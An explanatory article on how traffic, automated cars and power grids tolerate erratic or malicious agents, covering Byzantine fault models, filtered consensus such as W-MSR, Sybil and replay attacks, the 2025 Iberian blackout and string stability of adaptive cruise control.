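# Robustness of traffic, self-driving cars and power grids to erratic and malicious agents

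## Agents, faults and the three systems

Road traffic, automated driving and power grids all depend on many separate decision-makers that share a road or a network of wires. The robustness of such a system is how well it keeps performing while some of those decision-makers misbehave, which can mean anything from a driver's lapse to a planned attack. Its resilience is how well it recovers after a disturbance.

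In Phoenix, a speeding truck hit two driverless Waymo taxis that had stopped at an intersection, and three people were taken to hospital (*Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3*). On the San Francisco Bay Bridge in November 2022, a Tesla changed lanes and braked abruptly to a stop, causing an eight-vehicle crash that injured nine people and blocked traffic for over an hour (The Intercept, 2023). The driver blamed the car's "Full Self-Driving" software, but police could not confirm that it was active (ABC7 News, *Tesla 'full self-driving' triggered 8-car crash on Bay Bridge, driver tells police*, 2022). On 28 April 2025, half an hour before a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal, malfunctioning controls at one solar plant made the Iberian grid oscillate at 0.63 cycles per second, according to Bialek's *Iberian blackout* (2026). The plant was feeding in 250 MW at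 the time (Hackaday, *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula Blackout*, 2025), less than one per cent of what the two countries were generating.

### Agents and their policies

An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on its own decisions, such as a driver, an automated car or a solar plant's controller. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. An engineer may write the rule by hand, or a learning algorithm may produce it.

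A normal agent follows its intended policy. An erratic agent departs from its expected behaviour without intending harm, through error, malfunction or wrong settings. A malicious agent is controlled by someone who wants to harm the system. Other agents cannot see this difference in intent, so a car that brakes hard on an empty road looks the same from behind whether a sensor failed or an intruder sent the command. Theorists therefore mostly sort faults by what the faulty agent can do rather than by its motives.

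The vocabulary comes from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the standard distinction between a fault, which is a defect or an intrusion, and a failure, which is the point at which the service goes wrong. A wrong threshold in an inverter is a fault even if it causes no failure for years, or ever.

### A ladder of fault models

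The mildest fault is stopping. *SafeMPI*, a work on computer clusters, describes this "fail-stop" model as the simplest to diagnose, because the other machines notice that output has ceased. It also describes a "fail-stutter" variant, in which a machine slows down for a while and then recovers. Stopping is more harmful on a road or a grid than in a data centre, because a car that stops in a live lane becomes an obstacle and the grid loses the power that a stopped generator was supplying.

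At the next level, the agent keeps acting but acts at random. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026) use random actions to represent broken sensors and motors. Corrupted data also belongs at this level. *Decentralized Validation for Non-malicious Arbitrary Fault Tolerance in Paxos* (2020) treats it as a separate class of fault, with arbitrary effects that nobody directs.

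An agent with wrong settings is harder to catch because it behaves sensibly nearly all the time. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) recounts that investigators of the Iberian blackout found generators whose overvoltage protection was set to trip below the limits in the rules, and some that tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass.

The Byzantine agent is the least restricted kind. It may do or say anything, including different things to different neighbours. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals around a besieged city try to agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them spread confusion. Proofs usually assume that these agents have much more knowledge and power than any real attacker. In *Resilient consensus for multi-agent systems subject to differential privacy requirements*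 (2018), for example, they can collude and they know everything about the state of the others. That literature also uses "malicious" in a narrower sense, for an agent that breaks the rules but sends all its neighbours the same value. Here the word keeps its everyday meaning. *A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems* points out that the Byzantine model can represent random breakdowns as well as hacking.

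A design that withstands a given number of Byzantine agents therefore also withstands the same number of stopped, random or misconfigured ones. But always designing for Byzantine agents can make a system too cautious. Mguni and colleagues note that training against an opponent that always does its worst tends to have this effect, and an automated car that treats every nearby driver as a potential attacker would struggle to merge.

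### Failing alone and failing together

A fault model normally specifies the maximum number $t$ of agents that may be faulty, as *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) explains. Whether a given $t$ is realistic depends mostly on whether the agents fail independently.

Take 1,000 inverters, each with a 1 per cent chance of dropping out on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten drop out, and the chance of losing more than 30 is below one in ten million. Now suppose that the same 1 per cent comes from a single shared cause, such as a voltage threshold common to all of them. The average is still ten a day, but on 99 days out of 100 nothing happens and on the remaining day all 1,000 go. In general, if $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of $n$ agents that each fail with probability $p$, the number of failures has variance

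$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

With 1,000 agents, a correlation of just 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation. This is correlated failure, in which many agents fail together from one cause. It happened with rooftop solar in Spain, where data from two inverter manufacturers showed small systems tripping on overvoltage as the transmission grid's voltage rose, according to Power Magazine. No attacker was involved, but an attacker who finds one flaw in widely used software can produce the same pattern deliberately.

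Faults also differ in whether the agent sends a false message or takes a harmful physical action. A false message, such as a wrong speed broadcast to nearby cars or a false meter reading, does harm only if a receiver believes it, so the receiver can compare it with other reports and discard it. Agents can't discard a physical action this way, as with the braking of the Tesla on the Bay Bridge, which the cars behind it had to deal with. Defending against physical actions requires spare margin, such as a longer gap between cars or a larger power reserve. Many real faults involve both kinds of harm, since other agents observe a physical action and draw conclusions from it.

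### Roads and automated cars

Most of the theory of traffic rests on car-following, the policy by which a driver adjusts speed to the car in front. In its general form,

$$a = f(h,\; v,\; \Delta v),$$

where $a$ is the acceleration the driver chooses, $h$ the headway (the distance to the car ahead), $v$ the driver's own speed and $\Delta v$ the difference in speed between the two cars. Headway can also mean a time, the seconds a car needs to cover that distance. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), a driver-assistance function that sets a car's speed from the gap ahead, is a car-following policy in software. A line of cars has string stability if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from each car to the one behind.

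A fully automated car turns signals from cameras, and often radar or laser scanners, into a list of objects with positions and speeds. It predicts where each object may go over the next few seconds, then plans a path that keeps clear of those predicted positions. It repeats this cycle many times a second. An error at any stage passes to the next, so detecting an object that does not exist can make the car brake. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that Tesla owners complained of sudden drops of 10–20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle ahead, and that complaints increased after the company switched in 2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone.

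A self-driving car's policy depends on its predictions of what other agents will do. To plan a maneuver, the car must predict the actions of the driver in the next lane, and its planner usually assumes that this driver is more or less normal.

### Power grids

A power grid must match supply and demand from second to second. Any imbalance changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 cycles per second in Europe. When consumption exceeds generation, the heavy spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls throughout the connected network. Operators hold reserves to cover the shortfall. If the reserves run out, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to keep power on for the rest, which engineers call load shedding.

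Voltage behaves differently, because it is local. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between parts of the grid without doing useful work. Adding reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both at once. Bialek's tutorial gives the proportions, which amount to

$$Q_{\text{line}} \approx bV^2 - xI^2,$$

with $V$ the voltage, $I$ the current and $b$ and $x$ constants of the line. A lightly loaded line carries little current, so the first term wins and the voltage rises. Sending less power through a line can thus push the voltage up, which is not what most people would guess.

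Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the grid's alternating current. Small generators, batteries and controllable loads near consumers are called distributed energy resources. An inverter is an agent that can be programmed with different policies. Under voltage control, it measures the local voltage and absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises. Under a fixed power factor, it keeps reactive power in constant proportion to its useful output, regardless of the voltage. Spanish rules at the time of the blackout required the fixed proportion, so a plant that cut its output also absorbed less reactive power, just when the grid needed it to absorb more. Those plants were normal agents in the strict sense because they followed their intended policy, even though that policy was poor for the conditions.

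Generators and inverters also protect themselves by disconnecting when voltage or frequency stays outside a set range for longer than a set time. This can protect the equipment but harm the rest of the grid. Ride-through is the requirement to stay connected during a brief disturbance.

### Policies learned in teams

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error. After each action it receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and it learns to maximise the expected total

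$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several policies together in a shared environment. The next state then depends on everybody's actions at once, so each agent faces an environment that shifts as its companions learn. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list traffic-light control and automated driving among the applications. In the cooperative version, all agents share one team reward.

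Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning usually combines centralised training with decentralised execution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes it similarly. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) places it between two alternatives, one in which a central controller also runs the deployed team and one in which agents learn separately from the start. During training, a critic can take the full state $s$ and every agent's action as input, and it estimates how good the combination is, $Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. The critic is discarded after training, and each agent $i$ then uses only its own observation $o_i$ to draw an action from $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$.

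A car that cannot see round a corner relies on its training to predict what its teammates are doing there. During training, those teammates always did their part. Mguni and colleagues argue that coordination can break down badly once one agent stops doing its part.

### How few agents it takes

One bad agent is enough to cause a crash. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes of driverless Waymo cars and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. In half of those 48, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a traffic light. A stationary car's policy can do little to prevent such a crash, so the risk depends mainly on how many drivers the car meets. If one driver in 1,000 is dangerous, a car that meets 1,000 drivers has a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one dangerous driver.

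Traffic jams form only when the road is dense enough. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) had students drive identical cars round a 314 m ring inside a baseball stadium and varied the number of cars from 10 to 40. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars or fewer. With 28 or more it jammed, even without an obstacle or a misbehaving driver, though stretches of free flow also occurred at 28 to 30 cars. At the free-flow speed of 40 km/h, the threshold corresponds to a headway of about one second. On a Japanese expressway at 120 km/h, the critical density is about 25 cars per kilometre, or a headway of 1.2 seconds, which is close enough to suggest that the ring result reflects real traffic. The effect of a driver's lapse dies out below the critical density, but above it ordinary fluctuations are enough to cause a jam, and an erratic agent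 merely adds a larger one.

A blackout occurs when a disturbance exceeds one of the grid's margins, such as its reserve power or its voltage margin. Grid operators generally follow an "N-1" rule, which requires the grid to keep running after losing any single component. Before the Iberian collapse, reserves covered the sudden loss of 2 GW, equal to two nuclear units, out of total production of 37.5 GW, according to EPRI (2025), the US Electric Power Research Institute. Even a hundred rogue rooftop systems would be too small to matter against that reserve. The collapse was caused by high voltage rather than a shortage of reserve power. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the voltage margin was 5 kV for some generators and zero for others. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April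 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) classes the event as Europe's first overvoltage blackout.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Only a proof can cover every possible behaviour of a faulty agent or show that no algorithm can do a job. Lamport and colleagues proved that when the generals can send only spoken messages, they cannot reach agreement unless more than two-thirds of them are loyal. A proof holds only under its assumptions, however. Mguni and colleagues prove that their training method converges when a table or a linear function represents the values it learns, but they note that the guarantee does not extend directly to deep neural networks, which they use in their experiments.

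Simulation can test how an event would have gone under different conditions. The Iberian panel used it to show that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, and that more spinning mass would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. However, a simulated grid with the wrong trip thresholds will produce the wrong cascade, and Bialek notes that the causes of many disconnections remain unknown because operators could not observe small generators well.

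Experiments with real equipment include the delays and quirks that models leave out, and they can isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time, as Tadaki and colleagues did with density. They are also small and somewhat artificial. On the first day in the stadium, the drivers were so cautious that speed fluctuations did not grow with density, and the researchers set aside that day's data except for the warm-up runs. That was reasonable, but it shows how much a result about traffic can depend on how cautious 52 students feel.

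Observational records, such as crash databases and complaint files, show how often something happens in real use but are weaker evidence of why. US regulators closed their investigation of Tesla's phantom braking in 2026, judging the risk low, after reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026 (Mint, *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles*, 2026). Software updates probably explain much of the fall. But complaints had also gone up after Tesla announced a recall, which suggests that the count partly measures how many owners think of complaining. A low rate also doesn't rule out a single serious event, and the investigation covered only the Model 3 and Model Y, while the Bay Bridge car was a Model S.

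A case report reconstructs one failure in detail. It can prove that a chain of events is possible, even one that nobody had thought to model, and it often reveals faults that had gone unnoticed for years. It cannot show how often such failures happen, and it is hard to tell from one case how much each cause contributed when they all occurred together. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the Iberian blackout to "a combination of many interacting factors", and the panel expressly declined to assign liability in its report. Simulation can test which of those factors would have been harmless without the others.

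## How many hostile agents a network can tolerate

The number of hostile agents a network can tolerate depends on who can talk to whom and whether hostile agents can forge messages. Below, $F$ is the number of hostile agents a design must withstand (the $t$ of the previous section).

### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport and colleagues reduced their problem to one in which a commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the one he sent. Messages are spoken, so a lieutenant who passes an order on can change it.

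A commander sends orders to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Lieutenant 1 can't tell which, because he receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who hears "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat, and no rule for the lieutenants prevents it.

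The same limit applies to larger groups. Suppose some method let $3F$ generals cope with $F$ traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of $F$ generals. A single traitor among the three would control only $F$ parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. With unsigned messages, coping with $F$ traitors therefore requires at least $3F+1$ generals. Lamport and colleagues also show that agreeing on an attack time to within ten minutes is just as hard as agreeing on the exact time.

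Four generals can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order, each lieutenant relays what he heard to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three versions he holds. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still hold two true versions and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants hold the same three versions and so reach the same decision. More traitors require more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages grows rapidly. A single order takes 9 messages among four generals, 156 among seven (enough to tolerate two traitors) and 3,609 among ten (enough for three).

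Digital signatures remove the two-thirds requirement. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, a lieutenant can't pass on a false one, and a commander who signs two different orders reveals himself as a traitor. The loyal lieutenants forward every signed order they receive, so they all end up with the same set and apply the same fixed rule to it. This works for any number of traitors, as long as the loyal generals can reach one another without going through a traitor.

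A signature proves who sent a message but not that its content is true, so a hacked solar plant can sign a false voltage reading. Lamport and colleagues point out that agreement only ensures that every processor uses the same value, which may be meaningless if it came from a faulty sensor. They recommend several separate sensors for any important input.

### Averaging with a filter

Controllers on a road or a grid often need to agree on only one number, such as a common speed or a price, but each may be in contact with just a few neighbours. The usual method is repeated averaging, in which every agent replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values until all of them agree. A single stubborn agent, one that never changes its value, ruins this by pulling all the others to that value.

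LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a simple repair called W-MSR, for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. At every step, each normal agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the $F$ largest values above its own, or all of those above its own if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
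3. It averages what is left, always including its own value.

The agent does not try to work out who is lying, and it needs no map of the network.

Suppose five controllers are all in contact with one another. Four are honest and hold the values 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the fifth is malicious and always reports 100. If the honest controllers average all five values, they move to 29.2 after one step and converge to 100 over later steps. With W-MSR and $F=1$, the controller at 12 discards 10 and 100, averages 11, 12 and 13, and stays at 12.

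| Honest controller's value | Values it averages | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 |
| 11 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 12 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 13 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |

The honest controllers then settle at 12, although their true average is 11.5. If the liar had reported a steady 10 instead of 100, they would have settled at about 10.9. The liar can therefore shift the result, but not outside the range in which the honest controllers started. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that this safety property holds in any network where no agent has more than $F$ lying neighbours. In their simulation of 14 agents, a single malicious agent could still steer the group to any value within that range by starting at that value and never changing it. Whether that is tolerable depends on how wide the range is. It will usually be narrow for sensors that measure the same voltage, but much wider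 for cars that start out at very different speeds.

### Which networks are robust enough

Agents that stay within the range may still fail to agree, depending on the network. LeBlanc and colleagues show that connectivity, the traditional measure of a network's strength, is the wrong measure for filtering. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. In their example, there are two groups of four agents, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. Splitting this network takes the removal of five agents. But if one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, with $F=2$, each agent discards the two values it sees from the other group as extremes, so no agent ever changes its value, even though all of them are honest.

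How many hostile agents a network can tolerate depends on whether some agent has enough neighbours outside its own group. A network is $r$-robust if, for every two non-empty groups of agents that share no members, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group.

W-MSR reaches agreement on any $(2F+1)$-robust network. If the honest agents got stuck, there would be one group near the highest value and another near the lowest. One of the groups, say the high one, must contain an agent with at least $2F+1$ neighbours outside it. At most $F$ of these neighbours lie, so at least $F+1$ honest ones report lower values. The agent discards at most $F$ lower values, so it keeps at least one of these and moves down. The same argument applies until one of the groups is empty, so the honest agents can't have been stuck.

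The guarantee fails if an agent has only $2F$ neighbours. Suppose the agent holds the lowest value, and $F$ of its neighbours are hostile and copy that value exactly. The other $F$ are honest and report higher values, which the agent discards, so its value never changes.

The most robust network of $n$ agents is the fully linked one, which is $\lceil n/2\rceil$-robust (half of $n$, rounded up). A fully linked network of five controllers is therefore 3-robust, which just meets the $(2F+1)$ condition for $F=1$. That condition is sufficient but not always necessary. When liars can tell different neighbours different things, the exact condition is that the network is $(F+1)$-robust after the liars are removed. For a fully linked network, this means $n\ge 3F+1$, which is the same as the generals' bound.

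These proofs are easy to get slightly wrong. Lamport and colleagues warned that they knew of no area where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) reports that a computer check of the W-MSR proof found imprecise quantifiers in the main theorem and several missing steps. The check ended with a complete proof, so the result holds.

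### Power stations and platoons

In decentralised dispatch, power stations decide among themselves how much each should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost. Each station estimates a variable that acts as a price on the shared demand, sets its output accordingly and sends the estimate to its neighbours, so a false estimate can make honest stations generate the wrong amount. *Dual-domain Defenses for Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Resource Allocation* (2023) simulates this on a standard test grid with 54 generators, one of which, chosen at random, sends false messages. The undefended method failed, while versions that filtered the messages withstood several kinds of false message.

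Demand and wind change constantly. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) study stations that make a new decision every five minutes, 288 a day, without knowing future costs or demand. They filter the price messages and prove that the accumulated excess cost and mismatch with demand grow at most in proportion to time. This limits the average error per decision but does not make it shrink towards zero, as comparable methods do when there are no attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that growth in proportion to time is unavoidable under Byzantine attack.

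The benchmark also excludes the hostile stations. It requires the honest ones to generate the average demand per station, so if a hostile station generates nothing, its share of the demand goes unmet. A real grid would have to cover that share from reserves.

Cars can form a platoon, a line of vehicles that coordinate by radio. *Resilient Estimation and Control on k-Nearest Neighbor Platoons* (Pirani, Hashemi and colleagues, 2018) studies platoons in which each car communicates with the $k$ cars ahead of it and the $k$ behind. Such a platoon is $k$-robust, limited by the cars at either end, which have only $k$ neighbours. W-MSR then tolerates up to $\lfloor (k-1)/2\rfloor$ faulty cars among any car's neighbours, however long the platoon is. A conventional platoon, in which each car communicates only with the cars directly ahead and behind, has no guarantee against even one faulty car. In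 the paper's simulation of ten cars, $k=3$ was enough to overcome one faulty car.

At least one trial has taken place outside simulation. The Automotive Research Center's *Building Resilience and Safety in Autonomous, Networked Teams* (2020) describes a field test in which seven ground robots kept formation although one of them misbehaved and the others had no information about which one. The paper gives no error figures or number of runs, so it shows little beyond the fact that the algorithm can run on real machines.

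### Learning together over bad links

Agents that learn as a team can also exchange numbers and filter them. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the long-run cost (or reward) of taking each action in each situation and then acting optimally. This quantity is called a Q-value. In the distributed version, each agent sees only its own costs, so the agents must pool their Q-values to learn which actions are best for the group.

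W-MSR-style filtering can bias the result here when agent A accepts B's value but B discards A's. Earlier filtered methods therefore generally guaranteed only that the agents would end up near the best values. That can be inadequate, since a small error in a Q-value may make the wrong action look best.

Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, present a method by which all agents reach the exact optimum with probability 1. Each agent sends its Q-value to its neighbours, who pass it on to theirs. A receiver accepts a value only if at least $3F+1$ copies match, where $F$ is the maximum number of links an attacker can corrupt in each round. The attacker can produce at most $3F$ false copies, because corrupting $F$ links in the first round can give false values to $2F$ agents, one at each end of each link, and corrupting $F$ more in the second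 round can add another $F$ false copies.

This result depends on assuming a weaker attacker. In the model, called a Byzantine edge attack, every agent is honest and follows the algorithm, but in each round of communication an attacker may alter or drop the messages on up to $F$ links, in both directions. This is nearly the reverse of the generals' problem, where messages arrive intact but some of the generals lie. The theorem doesn't cover a hacked car that misreports its own costs, since in general nobody can compute the exact group optimum when some members may lie about their costs. The theorem also assumes that the number of situations and actions is finite and that the agents try every combination infinitely often. The second assumption is standard in Q-learning but impractical for cars in traffic.

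The network has to be dense as well. Any two agents must share either at least $6F+1$ neighbours or none (an agent counts as a shared neighbour if the two have a direct link), and the pairs that do share enough must connect the whole group. Lee and Panagou tested the method with ten simulated robots that had to learn which pair to assign to each of six tasks, while an attacker corrupted one random link per round. All agents learned the best pair for every task. With the older filter, they got four of the six wrong. But the recipe for building this network uses at least 42 of the 45 possible links, all to survive one bad link at a time. (What happens when a teammate itself turns hostile, in teams trained by deep learning, is a separate problem that a later section takes up.)

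### Choosing F, and paying for it

W-MSR needs a value of $F$ in advance, and a value that is too low or too high does harm. If a second liar that also reports 100 replaces the honest controller at 13, and $F$ stays at 1, the controller at 12 discards only one of the 100s, along with the 10. It then jumps to 41, violating the safety property in a single step. If $F$ is too high, agents discard good information, as in the two groups of four that never moved.

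*Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) criticises the filtering literature for rarely describing what happens when its assumptions fail. It proposes that each agent keep a fixed weight on its own starting value. The agents then never fully agree, but the error always has a known bound. In the paper's simulations, this method beat W-MSR, especially on sparse networks. An approximate answer with a known error bound may well be preferable when nobody can say how many attackers to expect.

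Adding links costs money and uses radio capacity. In a $(2F+1)$-robust network, every agent has at least $2F+1$ neighbours, so tolerating three hostile agents takes at least seven links per agent, and usually more. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) looks for networks that reach a given robustness with the fewest links. Checking the robustness of an existing network is harder still. The problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method solves it in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size. A platoon's robustness follows directly from its regular pattern of links, but a grid that has grown piecemeal over decades has no such pattern. Lee and Panagou's density condition is stricter but quick to check.

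A network's tolerance depends on which agents are hostile as well as how many, because an attacker can choose where to strike. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, give the example of a network that would break apart without one particular agent. If there are $n$ agents, a random fault hits that one with probability $1/n$, while an attacker who knows the network will target it deliberately. Years of safe operation under random faults are therefore weak evidence that a network can withstand an attack.

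### One attacker with many names

All these counts assume that each agent has only one identity. Lamport and colleagues explicitly assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. On an open radio channel, one attacker can pretend to be several cars (a Sybil attack). The controller that jumped to 41 would have done the same if both 100s had come from a single transmitter. Signatures help only if somebody controls who gets a key, because an attacker who can register ten keys can pose as ten cars.

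One defence is to look at the radio signal as well as the message. Several false identities that share one antenna tend to reach a receiver along the same path, and the receiver can turn such clues into a trust score. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, give every message a score between 0 and 1. A robot adds up each neighbour's scores after subtracting one half from each, and listens only to neighbours whose total is not negative. Because early totals are unreliable, it also keeps some weight on its own starting value:

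$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_t\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_t)\sum_j w_{ij}(t)\,x_j(t).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is robot $i$'s value at step $t$, the sum runs over the robot itself and the neighbours it currently trusts, $w_{ij}$ are the weights it gives them, and $\lambda_t$ shrinks towards zero as evidence builds up.

This method does not require a value for $F$. The honest robots reach agreement regardless of the number of attackers, as long as they remain suitably connected among themselves and the scores are right on average. Ballotta and colleagues simulated two merging platoons of five cars each, with three malicious cars present. Each car communicated with only two cars ahead and two behind, too few for the W-MSR guarantee to cover even one attacker. The honest cars still agreed on a speed close to the one they would have chosen without interference. When $\lambda_t$ shrank more slowly, they came closer to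 that speed but took longer to agree.

The main weakness is the time needed to detect attackers. In that simulation, honest cars scored 0.6 on average and malicious cars about 0.43, so a single message is weak evidence. The proven bound on the probability of mistaking an attacker for an honest neighbour falls below 1 per cent only after about 450 messages, or 45 seconds at ten messages a second. Real detection should be faster than this pessimistic bound, but merging cars don't have 45 seconds. Scores based on identity checks would also miss a hacked car that sends false data under its own identity through its own radio.

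### Catching the liar

Filtering doesn't identify hostile agents, so they can keep lying indefinitely. The alternative is to detect and exclude them. An agent that also receives its neighbours' inputs can recompute what each neighbour should have sent and flag any mismatch. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) also compensates for the errors a detected agent has already introduced, to try to recover the true average and not just some value within the range of honest agents' values. Recomputing can't expose an agent that lies only about its first measurement and then follows the rules exactly, but W-MSR limits the harm from that kind of lie.

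Some attackers replay old sensor readings so that operators see nothing wrong. The survey by Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram describes a defense called physical watermarking, in which the controller adds a small random signal to its commands and checks that the signal turns up in the measurements. Replayed readings won't contain that signal. Adding it makes control slightly worse, even when no one is attacking.

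### Shared flaws and physical actions

No choice of $F$ helps much against correlated failure. For 54 generators, the generals' bound allows at most 17 liars, so a firmware flaw shared by 18 of them is enough to exceed it. If every agent runs the same software, as in the robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once, the realistic $F$ is the whole fleet. Although theorists usually present the bound differently, it is still useful as a limit on how many agents should depend on any one supplier, software version or protection setting. If the agents' messages are unsigned, that limit is fewer than a third of them.

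Filtering also acts only on messages. In the platoon model of Pirani, Hashemi and colleagues, the values that the cars average exist in software and are separate from the cars' motion, so the cars can agree on a speed of 100 km/h while the one in front brakes to a stop.

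## How one agent's disturbance grows in traffic and in power grids

When a car brakes or a power station disconnects, nearby agents have to react, and their reactions can enlarge the disturbance even if they are all normal. How much it grows depends mostly on their policies and on how much margin the system has left.

### A braking wave in a line of cars

Suppose that every car in a lane sets its acceleration by the rule

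$$a = k_1(s-\tau v)+k_2(v_{\text{ahead}}-v),$$

where $s$ is the gap to the car ahead, $v$ the car's own speed and $\tau$ the time gap it tries to keep. The constant $k_1$ sets how strongly the car reacts to an error in the gap, and $k_2$ how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, used this rule to model a commercial ACC system. Their version also has a fixed standstill distance, which does not affect stability.

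In steady traffic all the cars have the same speed. Let $u$ be a small deviation of one car from that speed, and $u_{\text{ahead}}$ the deviation of the car in front. The gap changes at the rate $u_{\text{ahead}}-u$, so differentiating the rule once gives

$$\ddot u+(k_2+k_1\tau)\,\dot u+k_1u = k_2\,\dot u_{\text{ahead}}+k_1u_{\text{ahead}}.$$

Any disturbance is a sum of regular waves, so it is enough to follow one wave of angular frequency $\omega$ ($2\pi$ divided by its period). The ratio of a car's speed swing to that of the car ahead is

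$$|\Gamma(\omega)|=\sqrt{\frac{k_1^2+k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1-\omega^2)^2+(k_2+k_1\tau)^2\omega^2}}.$$

The wave does not grow if this ratio is at most 1. Squaring it and cancelling terms leaves $\omega^2+k_1^2\tau^2+2k_1k_2\tau-2k_1\ge 0$. Slow waves, with $\omega$ near zero, are the hardest to satisfy, so the line is string stable when

$$k_1\tau^2+2k_2\tau\ge 2.$$

With $k_1=0.1$ and $k_2=0.5$ (in units of seconds), a time gap of 1.2 s makes the left side 1.34, so the line of cars is unstable. Waves with periods above about 25 s grow, the fastest by 3.3 per cent per car. With a gap of 2 s, the left side is 2.4 and every wave shrinks. The line becomes stable at a gap of 1.7 s. A car that keeps a fixed distance whatever its speed has $\tau=0$, so it can never meet the condition. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) notes that researchers ruled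 out fixed spacing for this reason in the 1990s.

A disturbance that grows by 10 per cent at each car is $1.1^{20}\approx 6.7$ times as large after 20 cars, so a 2 km/h fluctuation in speed becomes one of about 13 km/h.

Gunter and colleagues fitted the rule to 18 tests of a 2015 luxury electric car. The left side of the condition is about 0.48 at the closest following setting and 0.95 at the furthest, so both are unstable. The fastest-growing wave grows by about 15 per cent per car at the closest setting and 4.5 per cent at the furthest. But the furthest setting amplifies only waves with periods above about 53 s and damps the rest. In a simulated line of these cars behind a sudden slowdown, the disturbance shrank over the first 15 cars and began to grow again only in lines of more than about 30. An unstable system can therefore look stable in a test with a short line of cars.

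Longer time gaps between cars reduce road capacity. At 108 km/h, with 5 m cars and an 8 m standstill distance, lengthening the time gap from 1.2 s to 2 s cuts a lane's flow from about 2,200 to 1,480 cars an hour.

### Why density and delay matter

Human drivers don't keep one time gap in all conditions. In the optimal velocity model, a driver has a target speed $V(s)$ for each gap and approaches it with a lag $T_r$:

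$$a=\frac{V(s)-v}{T_r}.$$

The same analysis shows that a disturbance does not grow if $V'(s)\le 1/(2T_r)$, where $V'$ is how much the target speed rises per extra metre of gap. On a nearly empty road $V'$ is close to zero, because a driver already going at the desired speed does not speed up when the gap grows from 200 to 210 m, so disturbances die out. In denser traffic the target speed depends strongly on the gap, and the condition can fail. This fits the critical density that Tadaki and colleagues found on their ring road.

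Korbmacher and colleagues state the condition as a time gap at least twice the lag. They give 1 to 2 s as the usual time gap for human drivers, so the lag can be at most 0.5 to 1 s.

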